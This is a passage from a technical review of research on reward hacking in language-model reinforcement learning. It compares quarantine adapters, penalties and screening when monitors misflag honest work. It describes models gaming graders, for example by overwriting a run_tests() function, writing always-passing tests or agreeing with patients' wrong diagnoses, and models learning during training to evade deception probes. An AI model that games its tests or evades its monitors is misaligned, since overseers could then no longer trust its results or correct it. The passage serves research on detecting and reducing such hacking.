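| 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

With complete isolation, the model did noticeably worse on ordinary stories because it no longer learned general English from the restricted ones. For their main experiments, Roland and colleagues chose a probability of 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for realistic text.

Under GRAFT's rule, the probability that a flagged episode also updates the retained parameters is zero. A developer worried about false positives could raise it, but whether this is wise depends on the monitor's precision. Suppose the monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is used, and 30% of flagged episodes are let through. In a batch of 1,024 episodes with a 2% hack rate, about 15 honest episodes and 5 hacks would reach the retained parameters. At a 38% hack rate, about 10 honest episodes and 105 hacks would. A few stray stories about a restricted topic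 do little harm to a story model, but reinforcement learning can turn a small tendency to hack into a large one. Letting these episodes through would therefore be a poor choice at the 38% hack rate and a doubtful one even at 2%.

### Repair after the deletion

Deleting quarantined parameters can also damage skills unrelated to the flagged material, because the rest of the network may have come to rely on those parameters. In the virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the quarantine was 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model, and the routed words included common ones such as "cell" and "gene". Deleting those units raised the model's loss by 1.687 on virology text, the intended target, and by 1.939 on general web text.

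After the researchers fine-tuned the model on general web text for only 32 steps, its general performance was almost fully restored, as measured by the recovery test described earlier. The model had kept most of its general knowledge and needed only a little more training to work without the missing units.

Training with the quarantine switched off should prevent most of this shock, and SGTM's confidently wanted group and GRAFT's anchor updates both do this. Roland and colleagues tested how much of this training a model needs by varying how often GRAM switches on a randomly chosen module for ordinary stories. When a module was on for 40% to 80% of these batches, the model had a compute ratio of about 0.93 on ordinary stories after they removed all the modules. When a module was always on, the ratio fell to 0.79 because the shared parameters had come to depend on it.

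GRAFT's main experiments use 1,024 ordinary episodes for every 64 anchors, so the quarantine adapter is on in 94% of episodes. That is above the range where GRAM held steady and close to the setting where it did badly. The figures don't transfer between the two systems, because GRAFT's adapters sit on top of a frozen model that already works without them. But if the deployed model does worse than expected on ordinary tasks, too few anchor episodes would be a plausible cause, and false positives may contribute little.

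The material that the quarantine was meant to capture is much harder to restore. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the whole SGTM model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps and about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the 137 million or so in the original training text. The model trained with the strict filter also needed 350 steps, and the one with the weak filter needed 325. A model whose biology had been suppressed after training, by a method called RMU, needed only 50.

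This is an advantage when the removed knowledge is dangerous, but it also means that restoring an honest skill quarantined by mistake may take about as much work as teaching it to a model that never saw it. There is one hint that some of the skill comes back sooner. SGTM's biology improved faster at first than that of weakly filtered models that were equally good at general text, although the filtered models later caught up. Part of the knowledge may therefore have been only superficially removed.

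Developers could instead keep a copy of the quarantine and reattach it, but it may not hold much worth keeping. In SGTM's default setup, the model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before the deletion, because the small quarantine had learned the subject poorly. A larger quarantine with looser masking reduced this penalty to 30% but made the later removal less complete (88% instead of 99%). Reattaching one of GRAM's modules, by contrast, brought its subject back to about the level of an ordinary model. In GRAFT, though, the adapter that holds the honest lookup table also holds the hacks, so reattaching it would bring back both.

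Fine-tuning on chosen examples avoids that problem if the developers know which method is missing. They could write a few hundred honest tables and train the deployed model on them, with no monitor involved. More reinforcement learning is less likely to help, because there is no fixed dataset that still contains the lost method, and the model has to write the method before training can reinforce it. If it now writes a table once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, a table will appear for fewer than 2% of the problems where one would work, and the same monitor may well flag it again.

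## Reinforcement learning experiments with a quarantine

Most of the evidence on honest skill under GRAFT comes from three sets of experiments by Ward and colleagues: an arithmetic game written in code, six toy tasks, and a supervised run on terminal tasks. They were studying missed hacks, so they designed the flags to be correct in all three. This makes the experiments much weaker evidence about honest work that a monitor quarantines by mistake.

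### What the monitors flagged

The arithmetic game, Countdown-Code, gives the model a few numbers and a target. In one published prompt, the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, so the intended answer is `44 + 19 + 35`. The model returns two files, one with its expression and one with the test that checks it. It can cheat by making the test always pass, by deleting the check that the expression uses each number once, or by changing the numbers and the target. The monitor flags only the always-passing test.

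An unusual expression can't trigger this monitor, because an honest answer doesn't need to touch the test. The closest thing to a false positive would be a correct expression returned with a test that always passes, and many developers would want to flag that anyway. The game also allows few unusual methods, since every solution is one line of arithmetic.

For the terminal tasks, the flagged set was a random 20% of the known hacks. Its precision was 100% according to the dataset's labels, but a language model helped assign those labels and may have made mistakes.

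The toy tasks are less clear-cut. A model with 135 million parameters earns one reward for doing the task and a separate one for the hack, so a flagged answer can also be right. In a task about household objects, the hack is to add words such as "actually" or "indeed":

| Answer | Task reward | Hack reward | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | Yes |
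| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | No (blind spot) |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

The second answer contains a correct fact, but only the quarantine adapter learns from it.

Another toy task comes closer to a real false positive. Each question starts with one of two personas, one of which includes an instruction to answer "with kindness and excitement". The hack is to use words such as "wonderful", "lovely" and "beautiful", and the monitor flags an answer only if it contains "beautiful". Using these words counts as a hack under either persona, but a model that calls something beautiful after being told to be kind and excited is arguably following its instructions.

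If so, GRAFT removed an honest way of answering. The deployed model's hack rate on this task was close to zero, so it had largely stopped using the five unflagged words too. A penalty can't explain the loss of those five, because anchor episodes in the toy tasks penalized only flagged answers and still gave the other words their full reward. The loss is small in absolute terms. The starting model used any of the six words in only 3% of its answers, so the deployed model mostly failed to pick up a rewarded habit rather than losing an existing one.

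The toy tasks could also show whether the deployed model loses facts that appear mainly in flagged answers. In a task about cities, the extra words earn a reward only when the city is in the Americas. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which ordinary training leads to a high rate of detectable hacks. Many correct answers about Buenos Aires would therefore eventually be flagged, while there would be less reason to flag answers about Tokyo. If flagged facts are lost, the deployed model should do worse on cities in the Americas. The published results give one task score per environment, and splitting that score by continent would easily test this. Unflagged anchor answers about the same cities would make any gap smaller.

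### Honest skill in the arithmetic game

Qwen3-8B did get better at the arithmetic game while its hacking almost disappeared. An appendix table gives these results:

| Model | Task performance | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT | 79.2% | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 77.8% | 0.4% |

GRAFT's gain is 19 percentage points in the table but about 16 in the paper's main text. The table doesn't define "task performance", so the two figures may come from different tests. By either figure, the retained adapter learned a good deal of honest arithmetic, even though at times more than a third of the attempts trained only the quarantine.

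The quarantine's advantage over other methods depended on how much of the training could be hacked. Ward and colleagues repeated the experiment with hacking rewarded on only half of the prompts. The other half were secure prompts, which told the model that its edits to the test would be ignored. Every method then reached roughly the same task performance, since the model could keep learning arithmetic on the secure prompts even if it always hacked the rest. Secure prompts would probably help with false positives too, if the monitor's flags don't apply to those prompts.

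Developers could add to the harm from false positives when they choose between finished models. They normally can't see the true solve rate, so Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate using only the reward and the monitor's flags. Separately, to illustrate how a developer might choose a model to release, they scored each candidate by its reward minus twice its rate of detectable hacks. Under that score, an honest solution that the monitor flags contributes 1 − 2 = −1, and a failed attempt contributes 0. A developer using it would prefer a model that fails a problem to one that solves it with a method the monitor flags. So even if a misflagged method survived training and the deletion, the developer might discard the models that kept it.

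### Missing flags and wrong flags

Ward and colleagues tested how well GRAFT works when the monitor misses more hacks. In the toy tasks, they flagged each detectable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. Models trained with GRAFT hacked less than models trained with a penalty at every setting, and in many cases GRAFT still greatly reduced hacking when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable hacks. However, the GRAFT models often did worse on the intended task than the penalty models.

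These runs included no deliberately flagged honest answers, so their success doesn't show that GRAFT tolerates false positives. *Beyond Data Filtering* credits absorption for its method's robustness to noisy labels, but absorption can't help with flagged honest episodes, because the mask has already blocked them from updating the retained parameters.

No published reinforcement learning run appears to have deliberately sent honest episodes to the quarantine. Trying it would take little work or compute, since the GRAFT code is public and a run of the arithmetic game takes two to four hours on one GPU. One version would flag every honest solution that uses division, then test the deployed model on puzzles that need it. For example, the only way to reach 33 from 12, 4 and 30 is to divide 12 by 4 and add 30. A second run could flag the same number of honest solutions at random. If the first model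 did poorly on division puzzles and the second didn't, the damage would come from concentrating the errors on one method, as the earlier arithmetic suggests.

In the toy addition task, the pattern of the monitor's errors mattered a lot, although those errors were missed hacks rather than misflagged honest solutions. The monitor normally flags answers containing "indeed" and misses those that use only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. The starting model used one of the four words in 14.7% of its answers and used only words from the originally missed group in 2.8%, so the swapped monitor could catch only about a fifth of the early hacks.

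Flagging a random tenth of the hacks was often sufficient in the recall experiment, so low recall alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The monitor never flagged the most common form of the hack, and what the quarantine learned from the rarer form didn't generalize to the common one.

This failure is mildly reassuring for honest methods. A quarantine that has learned one way of emphasising an answer doesn't necessarily take over a very similar way. An honest method that the model already uses often, and that the monitor never flags, might therefore survive even if the monitor always flags a similar but rarer one. In the kindness task, however, the unflagged words disappeared along with the flagged one. Ward and colleagues suggest that swapping the groups did little harm in that task and the city task because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

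### A model that wouldn't hack when told to

The supervised run used Qwen3-32B and recorded attempts from Terminal Wrench. Half of the training examples were hacks, and a fifth of those hacks were flagged. The flagged hacks made up 10% of all the examples, and about 44% of the unflagged examples were hacks. Ward and colleagues then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to find weaknesses in the grading and avoid the intended solution.

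With that prompt, the GRAFT model hacked none of the tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on the legitimate solutions each hacked roughly 30%. The researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly. It solved tasks correctly as often as the model trained only on legitimate solutions.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be desirable, because the model is ignoring its instructions. The prompt describes an authorised test in a sandbox, where looking for weaknesses is the honest way to do the job. GRAFT removed a behaviour that the starting model already had, in a setting where a user might legitimately want it. The small decline in the arithmetic game also suggests that a behaviour learned by the quarantine can end up below its original level, but this result is stronger evidence. Learning from honest solutions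 can't fully explain the drop, because the model that was trained only on honest solutions still hacked at the original rate.

One possible explanation is overcorrection. The quarantine adapter makes hacking more likely, so each honest example trains both adapters to make it less likely. After the developers delete the quarantine adapter, the retained adapter still suppresses hacking, though nothing is now encouraging it. Ward and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and the effect would probably be weaker in reinforcement learning, where the advantages of the unflagged responses in a group sum to zero, so much of it would cancel. If it does happen, honest lookup tables that the monitor often flags could become rarer than they were before training.

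Without the prompt, the results are less clear. Most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. One of them, a version of GRAFT that trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, solved more tasks correctly than the routed version. Routing may have reduced the number of correct solutions, but each method had only one training run, and the error bars are wide.

### Skill lost when the flags are right

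As explained earlier, useful skills can end up in the quarantine adapter without any false positives, and the clearest sign is the drop of 3 to 7 points after deletion on four alternative coding prompts. With prompts closer to those in training, deletion had the opposite effect:

| Training and configuration | HumanEval | LeetCode with editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.5% | 28.7% |
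| GRAFT, both adapters | 67.0% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, quarantine deleted | 68.9% | 31.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 72.5% | 29.0% |
| Anchor problems only | 75.1% | 46.4% |

HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems. Its column gives the share of programs that passed every test, and the LeetCode column gives the average share of hidden tests passed. Ward and colleagues trained all of these models on the arithmetic game except the last, which they trained only on the LeetCode problems used as anchors.

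With the quarantine adapter attached, the model hacked on 8.7% of HumanEval attempts and 39.6% of LeetCode attempts. Deleting the adapter turned some of those attempts back into honest ones, which could hide a loss of skill. On the four alternative prompts, the adapter added almost no hacking, so deleting it could recover few honest attempts to offset the loss. That may be why the loss is visible only on those prompts.

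Routing itself may also lower performance. On HumanEval, the version without routing scored 3.6 points higher than the deployed GRAFT model, more than the reported seed-to-seed error would explain. However, this result came from only three training runs, and on LeetCode the deployed GRAFT model scored higher.

These results show that deletion can make the model 5 points worse even when the monitor has flagged no honest work, so a drop of that size doesn't by itself show that the monitor made mistakes. To measure the harm from false positives, researchers would have to compare the drop with one from an otherwise identical run whose flags were all correct.

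### How much anchors can protect

Leaving out the anchor updates lowered task performance by 1.4 points in the arithmetic game, which could be chance. In the toy tasks, it lowered performance to near zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third, apparently because the retained adapter had come to depend on the quarantine adapter. Training length may partly explain the difference, since the arithmetic runs lasted 200 steps and the toy runs lasted 500 to 2,000. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would also become critical in the arithmetic game with longer training.

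The model may also learn much of the task from the anchors. In another version of the toy experiments, the anchors came from prompts that couldn't be hacked. With up to 16 ordinary episodes for each anchor episode, the deployed model still improved without hacking. But Ward and colleagues couldn't rule out that the anchors caused the improvement, because training on the anchors alone often gave better task performance.

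Whether this helps a misflagged method depends on where the anchors come from. The secure LeetCode anchors could preserve a misflagged programming habit, but not a trick specific to the arithmetic game. The penalised anchors in the main toy experiments would train the model against a misflagged method. In the terminal run, the anchors were a random 1% of the unflagged data, so they could include unflagged examples of a misflagged method but not the misflagged solutions themselves.

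Secure anchors are the most useful kind, and developers could adapt them to honest methods that they know the monitor tends to flag. To protect lookup tables, for example, they could add secure problems with very small inputs. With four anchor problems per batch, a run of 200 batches contains 800 anchor problems. If 5% of them have small inputs, the model makes 640 attempts at those 40 problems, and if the retained adapter writes a table in 1% of those attempts, the run produces only about six tables. More anchors of this kind would help, as would starting with supervised examples so that lookup tables appear more often.

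Problems with secure graders are probably more useful for finding false positives than for repairing them. If the model can't hack the grader, any flagged attempt that earns full reward is a correct solution. Developers could run the monitor on these attempts without acting on its flags, then sort the flagged solutions by method. A flagged attempt that fails isn't necessarily a false positive, because the model may have tried a hack that didn't work. The check works only if the grader is secure, which Ward and colleagues note may be hard to arrange. They suggest that developers could verify easier environments and use those.

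### Dividing the work between monitors

Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some to set penalties and others to route updates to the quarantined parameters. Developers could divide the monitors by false-positive rate. A rule that detects always-passing tests almost never flags honest work, so they could safely use it to set penalties. A language model judge that tends to flag lookup tables would do less harm as a router, because a wrong flag would then give the deployed model no update instead of a negative one.

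Under this division, the second monitor has fewer real hacks to find if the penalty eliminates the most common one. Suppose the second monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, as in the earlier example, and the penalty reduces hacking from 38% of attempts to 2%. The monitor's precision falls from 92% to 27%. The quarantine adapter would learn mostly from honest episodes and might see too few hacks to absorb the ones that both monitors miss. Developers would then have to decide whether the remaining hacks are common or serious enough to justify routing.

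None of the experiments tested this arrangement or used a language model judge as the router. The monitors in the reinforcement learning runs were simple rules with deliberately chosen blind spots. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as "limited to small models and simple monitors". This limitation matters more for false positives than for missed hacks, because a judge has many opportunities to misread unusual honest code, while a rule that checks for an always-passing test has almost none.

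### Steering vectors as routers

The 2026 forum post on steering vectors, which Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work, describes an attempt to route without labelled training episodes. The experimenter wrote pairs of hacking and clean solutions to the same problems and averaged the differences in the model's internal activations. The experimenter then used the resulting direction, called a steering vector, as the router, to judge whether a new attempt looked like a hack.

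The experimenter scored each vector by F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

A detector with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67. Swapping the two figures lowers the score to 0.44. The experimenter favoured precision because the post argues that routing needs a high-precision classifier.

The vectors did badly on attempts that the model had generated itself:

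| Where the direction was measured | Fitted to true labels | Model-written pairs | Hand-written pairs | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal activations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gradients of the weights | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Adapter's inner layer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter's output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The placebo was a direction separating text about vampires from text about werewolves. The best vector made without true labels scored 0.45, and the best one fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69.

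Like AUC, F0.5 doesn't measure how many honest episodes a detector flags. A score of 0.45 could come from a detector that flags only hacks but catches just 14% of them, or from one that catches every hack but is wrong in 60% of its flags. Under routing, only the second detector could harm honest solutions, possibly a great deal.

The placebo had looked much better in an earlier version of the experiment. Without routing, the deployed model hacked on 32.3% of attempts. Routing by either the real hack direction or the vampire direction reduced this to zero, and routing by a random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

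This happened because the training setup allowed a shortcut. To make hacking appear sooner, the experimenter had added about four hacks from another source to each batch of 32 attempts, but no honest solutions from that source. The vectors could therefore succeed by separating the added attempts from the model's own. An honest solution from the same source would probably have gone to the quarantine too, and the hack rate would not have shown this.

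The terminal run has a similar gap, because Ward and colleagues left out the legitimate solutions written under the hacking prompt. The quarantine adapter could have learned the style of an agent following that prompt as well as the hacks. Adding the omitted solutions to the flagged set would test what happens to honest solutions that share incidental features with hacks.

After the vectors failed as classifiers, the experimenter tried a version with no router. The two halves of an adapter started out pointing in opposite directions along the hack vector, and both trained on every episode. The experimenter expected hacks to strengthen the half that started in the hack direction. The trained model hacked on 52.9% of attempts. With that half deleted, it hacked on 19.5% and solved the problem on 17.2%.

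It isn't clear how much the starting direction contributed. A control with the directions reversed ended up almost the same, with 22% hacking and 15% solving, and the evaluation used only 32 problems.

This design has no flags, so it can't produce a false positive in the usual sense. But the model could still lose part of what it learns from an honest table. If the table's gradient resembles that of a hard-coded hack, more of that learning could go into the hack-leaning half, which the experimenter deletes.

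## Penalties and filtering with monitors that make mistakes

No routing experiment has used a monitor deliberately set to misflag honest work. Wong and colleagues have tested such monitors without a quarantine, training models against simulated monitors with known error rates and penalising every flagged episode. Other researchers have studied graders that reject correct answers, which affects a model much as penalising an honest episode does.

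### Errors added at random

The experiments use the LeetCode environment described earlier, where Qwen3-4B can replace the grader's `run_tests()` function. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, even if the model wrote those tests itself. Each run lasts 400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. Wong and colleagues repeated every setting with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the problems. They left out problems that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts, and its average success rate on the rest was about 20%.

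A run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half the untrained model's share. Without a monitor, all ten runs were hacked.

The environment provides true labels for which episodes are hacks, so the researchers could build a monitor of any accuracy by flipping some of those labels at random. A 90% monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts, a 70% monitor flags 70% and 30%, and a 50% monitor flags half of each. Before training, the model tried to use the loophole in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, so more than 99% of the 90% monitor's early flags would fall on honest work.

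Each flag subtracted 3 from the reward. A flagged correct solution therefore earned 0.5, the same as an unflagged program that compiled but failed.

More accurate simulated monitors led to less hacking and better coding. The 90% and 70% simulated monitors did at least as well on both measures as real monitors that tested as equally or more accurate. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in hacking. Models trained against the standard language model judge coded only slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained against the deception probe coded slightly worse than it.

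The number of errors doesn't explain this difference. At its standard setting, the deception probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest programs, which gives it a J (1 minus both error rates) of 0.41, close to the 70% simulated monitor's 0.40. But the simulated monitor's errors are random, while models can learn during training to evade a real monitor. The simulated runs therefore show how much harm false positives do under unusually favourable conditions.

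### What hacking and honest work earn

Wong and colleagues explain the results by comparing expected rewards. Under the 90% monitor, a successful hack earns 3.5 if it escapes and 0.5 if it is flagged, so on average it earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time at the stage when hacking usually takes off, and they earn about 1.25. That figure is correct if the monitor penalises a tenth of all honest attempts, including failed ones:

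0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The table repeats this calculation for the other monitors. Its last column shows how much of the variation in honest attempts' rewards comes from random penalties rather than from whether the program works.

| Monitor | Expected reward for a hack | Expected reward for an honest attempt | Variation caused by random penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 | 0% |
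| 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 | 48% |
| 50% accurate | 2.00 | 0.05 | 52% |

With a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, honest attempts earn more on average than hacks only if the model's success rate is more than twice the monitor's error rate. For the 90% monitor, that means a success rate above 20%. The model may meet that condition on average and still fall short on the hardest problems. On a problem it never solves, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 and a hack earns 0.8.

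Easier problems favour honest work over reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues used a training set on which the model started with a 49% success rate, the model hacked in only six of ten unmonitored runs.

A larger penalty can also make honest attempts earn more than hacking on average. If the penalty is w times the reward for a correct solution and the success rate is s, this happens when w × J is greater than 1 − s. With the 70% monitor and a 35% success rate, w has to be above about 1.6. But a larger penalty also takes more reward from honest solutions that are wrongly flagged. At w = 2, a flagged correct solution earns 3.5 − 6 = −2.5, which is 3 points less than an unflagged failure.

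The worst results came from combining this double weight with a penalty that grew with the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model almost stopped producing correct programs but did not turn to hacking. In the example that Wong and colleagues describe in detail, nearly all of the flagged episodes were false positives, and the model ended up submitting programs that made no attempt at the problem because these escaped the penalty. Overall, 12 of the paper's 670 runs collapsed in this way.

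### Penalties compared with screening

The 2026 paper followed a smaller round of experiments in 2025, which used three seeds and 200 steps. In that round, the same researchers used simulated monitors both to penalise flagged episodes and to screen them out. These are some of the results from the two rounds:

| Round | Monitor | Treatment of flagged episodes | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Perfect | Penalty | About 0% of answers |
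| 2025 | Perfect | Screening | 0.9% of answers |
| 2025 | 90% accurate | Penalty | 15% of answers on average, with one of three runs hacked |
| 2026 | Perfect | Screening | Four of ten runs hacked |

In the 2025 round, inaccurate penalties harmed coding more than inaccurate screening did. At the average monitor accuracy of 75%, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But penalties were better at preventing hacking, which rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and only one of the penalty runs.

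These figures don't isolate the effect of false positives, because a less accurate monitor also misses more hacks. Runs taken over by hacking tend to lose coding skill, and more of the screening runs were taken over. Screening's true advantage for honest work could therefore be larger than 2.3 points.

Such an advantage would make sense because a penalty can train the model against a working program, as in the eight-attempt example. Penalties may also slow the last stage of learning, according to a mathematical model by Rad and colleagues. When almost every attempt passes, the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula is small, so the few remaining failures produce strong updates. If a grader randomly rejects some correct answers, the standard deviation stays large and the updates stay weak. Late in training, the share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training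 time, instead of the 1/t² expected with a grader that never rejects a correct answer. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as much total training time, instead of about three times as much.

Random penalties on honest work would have the same effect. Screening and GRAFT both avoid this because neither includes penalised rewards in the standard deviation.

The 2026 paper doesn't settle whether the 2025 finding holds, because it reports results for simulated monitors only when they were used as penalties. For probes, it recommends screening over penalties, mainly because screening didn't teach the model to evade them. Screening brought no benefit with judges. The paper's overall assessment is also more cautious than that of an intermediate version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which describes the best methods as comparable to training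 without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The 2026 paper concludes that no method fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance.

Perfect screening failed because correct programs that replaced `run_tests()` didn't count as hacks and so stayed in training. Training on them made replacing the function more common, and the model then began to do it with wrong solutions too. Routing with GRAFT would also let these unflagged programs update the retained parameters, although a quarantine adapter trained on the real hacks might absorb some of what the model learns from them.

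### Dropping half of the honest answers

In another environment, Wong and colleagues tested screening with a very high false-positive rate. A model answers questions from patients, who suggest the correct diagnosis in half the questions and a wrong one in the other half. The model earns full reward for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half reward for the hack, which is agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.

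On held-out data, the best probe-based version screened out 75% of hacks and 48% of other answers. It reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with the unmonitored runs. Average medical performance fell by only 1.2 points, which is surprisingly little given that nearly half of the honest answers were lost. However, this version also used easier questions, which may have hidden some of the damage.

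The average may not show which honest answers were lost. When a patient's suggestion is correct, a good answer agrees with it, and a probe trained to detect sycophancy might well flag that agreement, which is the medical equivalent of the honest lookup table. The researchers measured performance on questions without suggestions, so a model that had become less likely to agree with correct suggestions could still have scored well.

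### Correct answers that graders reject

Rule-based graders for mathematics make a similar mistake when they reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. Gupta and Joshi report that such graders accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. A rejection reduces the reward from 1 to 0, so it works like a penalty equal to the full reward. Studies of these graders are therefore better evidence about penalties than about routing.

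*TinyV* (2025) found that wrongly rejecting answers reduces the useful training signal, particularly early in training. These rejections were mainly caused by ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting them with a small language model raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46, so the mistakes had lowered the score as well as delaying progress.

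The same work also found that models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers were hard to check. This is closer to the loss of a method, since leaving out material that a grader handles badly can create a gap in the model's skills. But that training left out whole questions, while a monitor that flags an unusual program may leave other solutions to the same problem.

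Adjusting the updates can restore some of the lost signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* estimates how often a grader rejects correct answers and corrects the training gradient accordingly. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the rejections depended on the answer's format, but gains with real graders were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. A developer using screening could similarly give more weight to the honest episodes that remain. This would make up for the lost quantity, but it could not recover a type of solution that the monitor had removed entirely, such as lookup tables.

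Studies disagree about how much error a model can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen tolerated this for up to 70% of mathematics and science questions, but at 50% Llama got worse, as did Qwen on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found clear harm at 50%, and five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO. The first study may have had fewer wrong labels than it intended. Gupta and Joshi note that when one group of researchers checked labels made from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were correct.

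The errors in both experiments are harsher than a monitor's false positive, because a wrong reference answer makes the grader reject the correct answer and also reward a particular wrong one.

### Whether the variety of solutions shrinks

Researchers usually check for lost variety using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If training makes a model more reliable but reduces the range of solutions it tries, pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls.

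Egashira and colleagues measured both in their decimal arithmetic experiments:

| Training | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@16 | OLMo, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sampling temperature 0.6) | 53.3 | 93.8 | 28.3 | 81.0 |
| Correct grader | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Random 20% of correct answers rejected | 85.3 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Random 50% of correct answers rejected | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
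| Correct answers with a common format marker rejected | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |

For Qwen, training with a correct grader lowered pass@16 by 2.8 points. Rejecting answers with the format marker lowered it by another 2.2 points, while pass@1 barely changed. This is consistent with the idea that errors tied to a form of answer reduce variety without much effect on pass@1. But the additional drop amounts to about 11 of the 500 test questions, and the effect was about half as large for OLMo.

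OLMo's pass@1 fell by 13.5 points when half of its correct answers were rejected at random, compared with 0.5 points for the format marker. The model could avoid the marker but not the random rejections. Random errors are therefore not always the milder kind when training has a fixed length.

Gupta and Joshi describe a larger hidden loss in models trained on rewards they generate themselves, for example by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% were newly learned, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. Rewarding the most common answer is always biased against unusual ones, so comparing it to a monitor that flags unusual programs is reasonable, though far from exact.

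In Rad and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning can't bring back a solution type whose probability has reached zero, which also supports the earlier point that a lost method is hard to recover.

None of these results measures how many methods a model knows. Pass@k counts problems solved, so a model that always writes a search for the queens problem gets the same credit for it as one that also knows the table. To detect the loss of the table, researchers would have to sort correct programs by method and compare how often each method appears before and after training.

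### How far this applies to routing

Screening most closely matches what happens to GRAFT's retained parameters, so the good medical results suggest that a routed model could also keep its average skill despite many false positives. But these experiments had no quarantine. Quarantine could remove more honest skill through absorption, or preserve some by keeping flagged methods in use during training.

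The choice of threshold may not transfer either. Wong and colleagues recommend setting monitors to catch as many hacks as possible and accepting a high false-positive rate. The earlier argument for a strict threshold under routing depends on absorption, so developers who doubt that absorption works well in their system would have reason to use the looser threshold that Wong and colleagues recommend.

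The simulated monitors make errors at random, so they can't show which honest strategies would survive a monitor that flags some methods more than others. Developers could check a real monitor for this bias before training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests mathematics graders by rewriting a correct answer in ways that can't change its meaning, so any rejection of the rewritten answer is a mistake. It then sorts the mistakes by type of rewriting, because an overall rate of 6% doesn't show which correct answers are rejected. A developer could similarly take a correct search for the queens problem, write the equivalent table, and see whether the monitor flags only the table.

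*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe during training is generally not enough to guarantee fewer rewarded mistakes without also losing correct answers. The paper's remedy uses audits that independently check whether some of the answers are correct. In its experiments, these partial audits reduced rewarded mistakes and increased correct answers.
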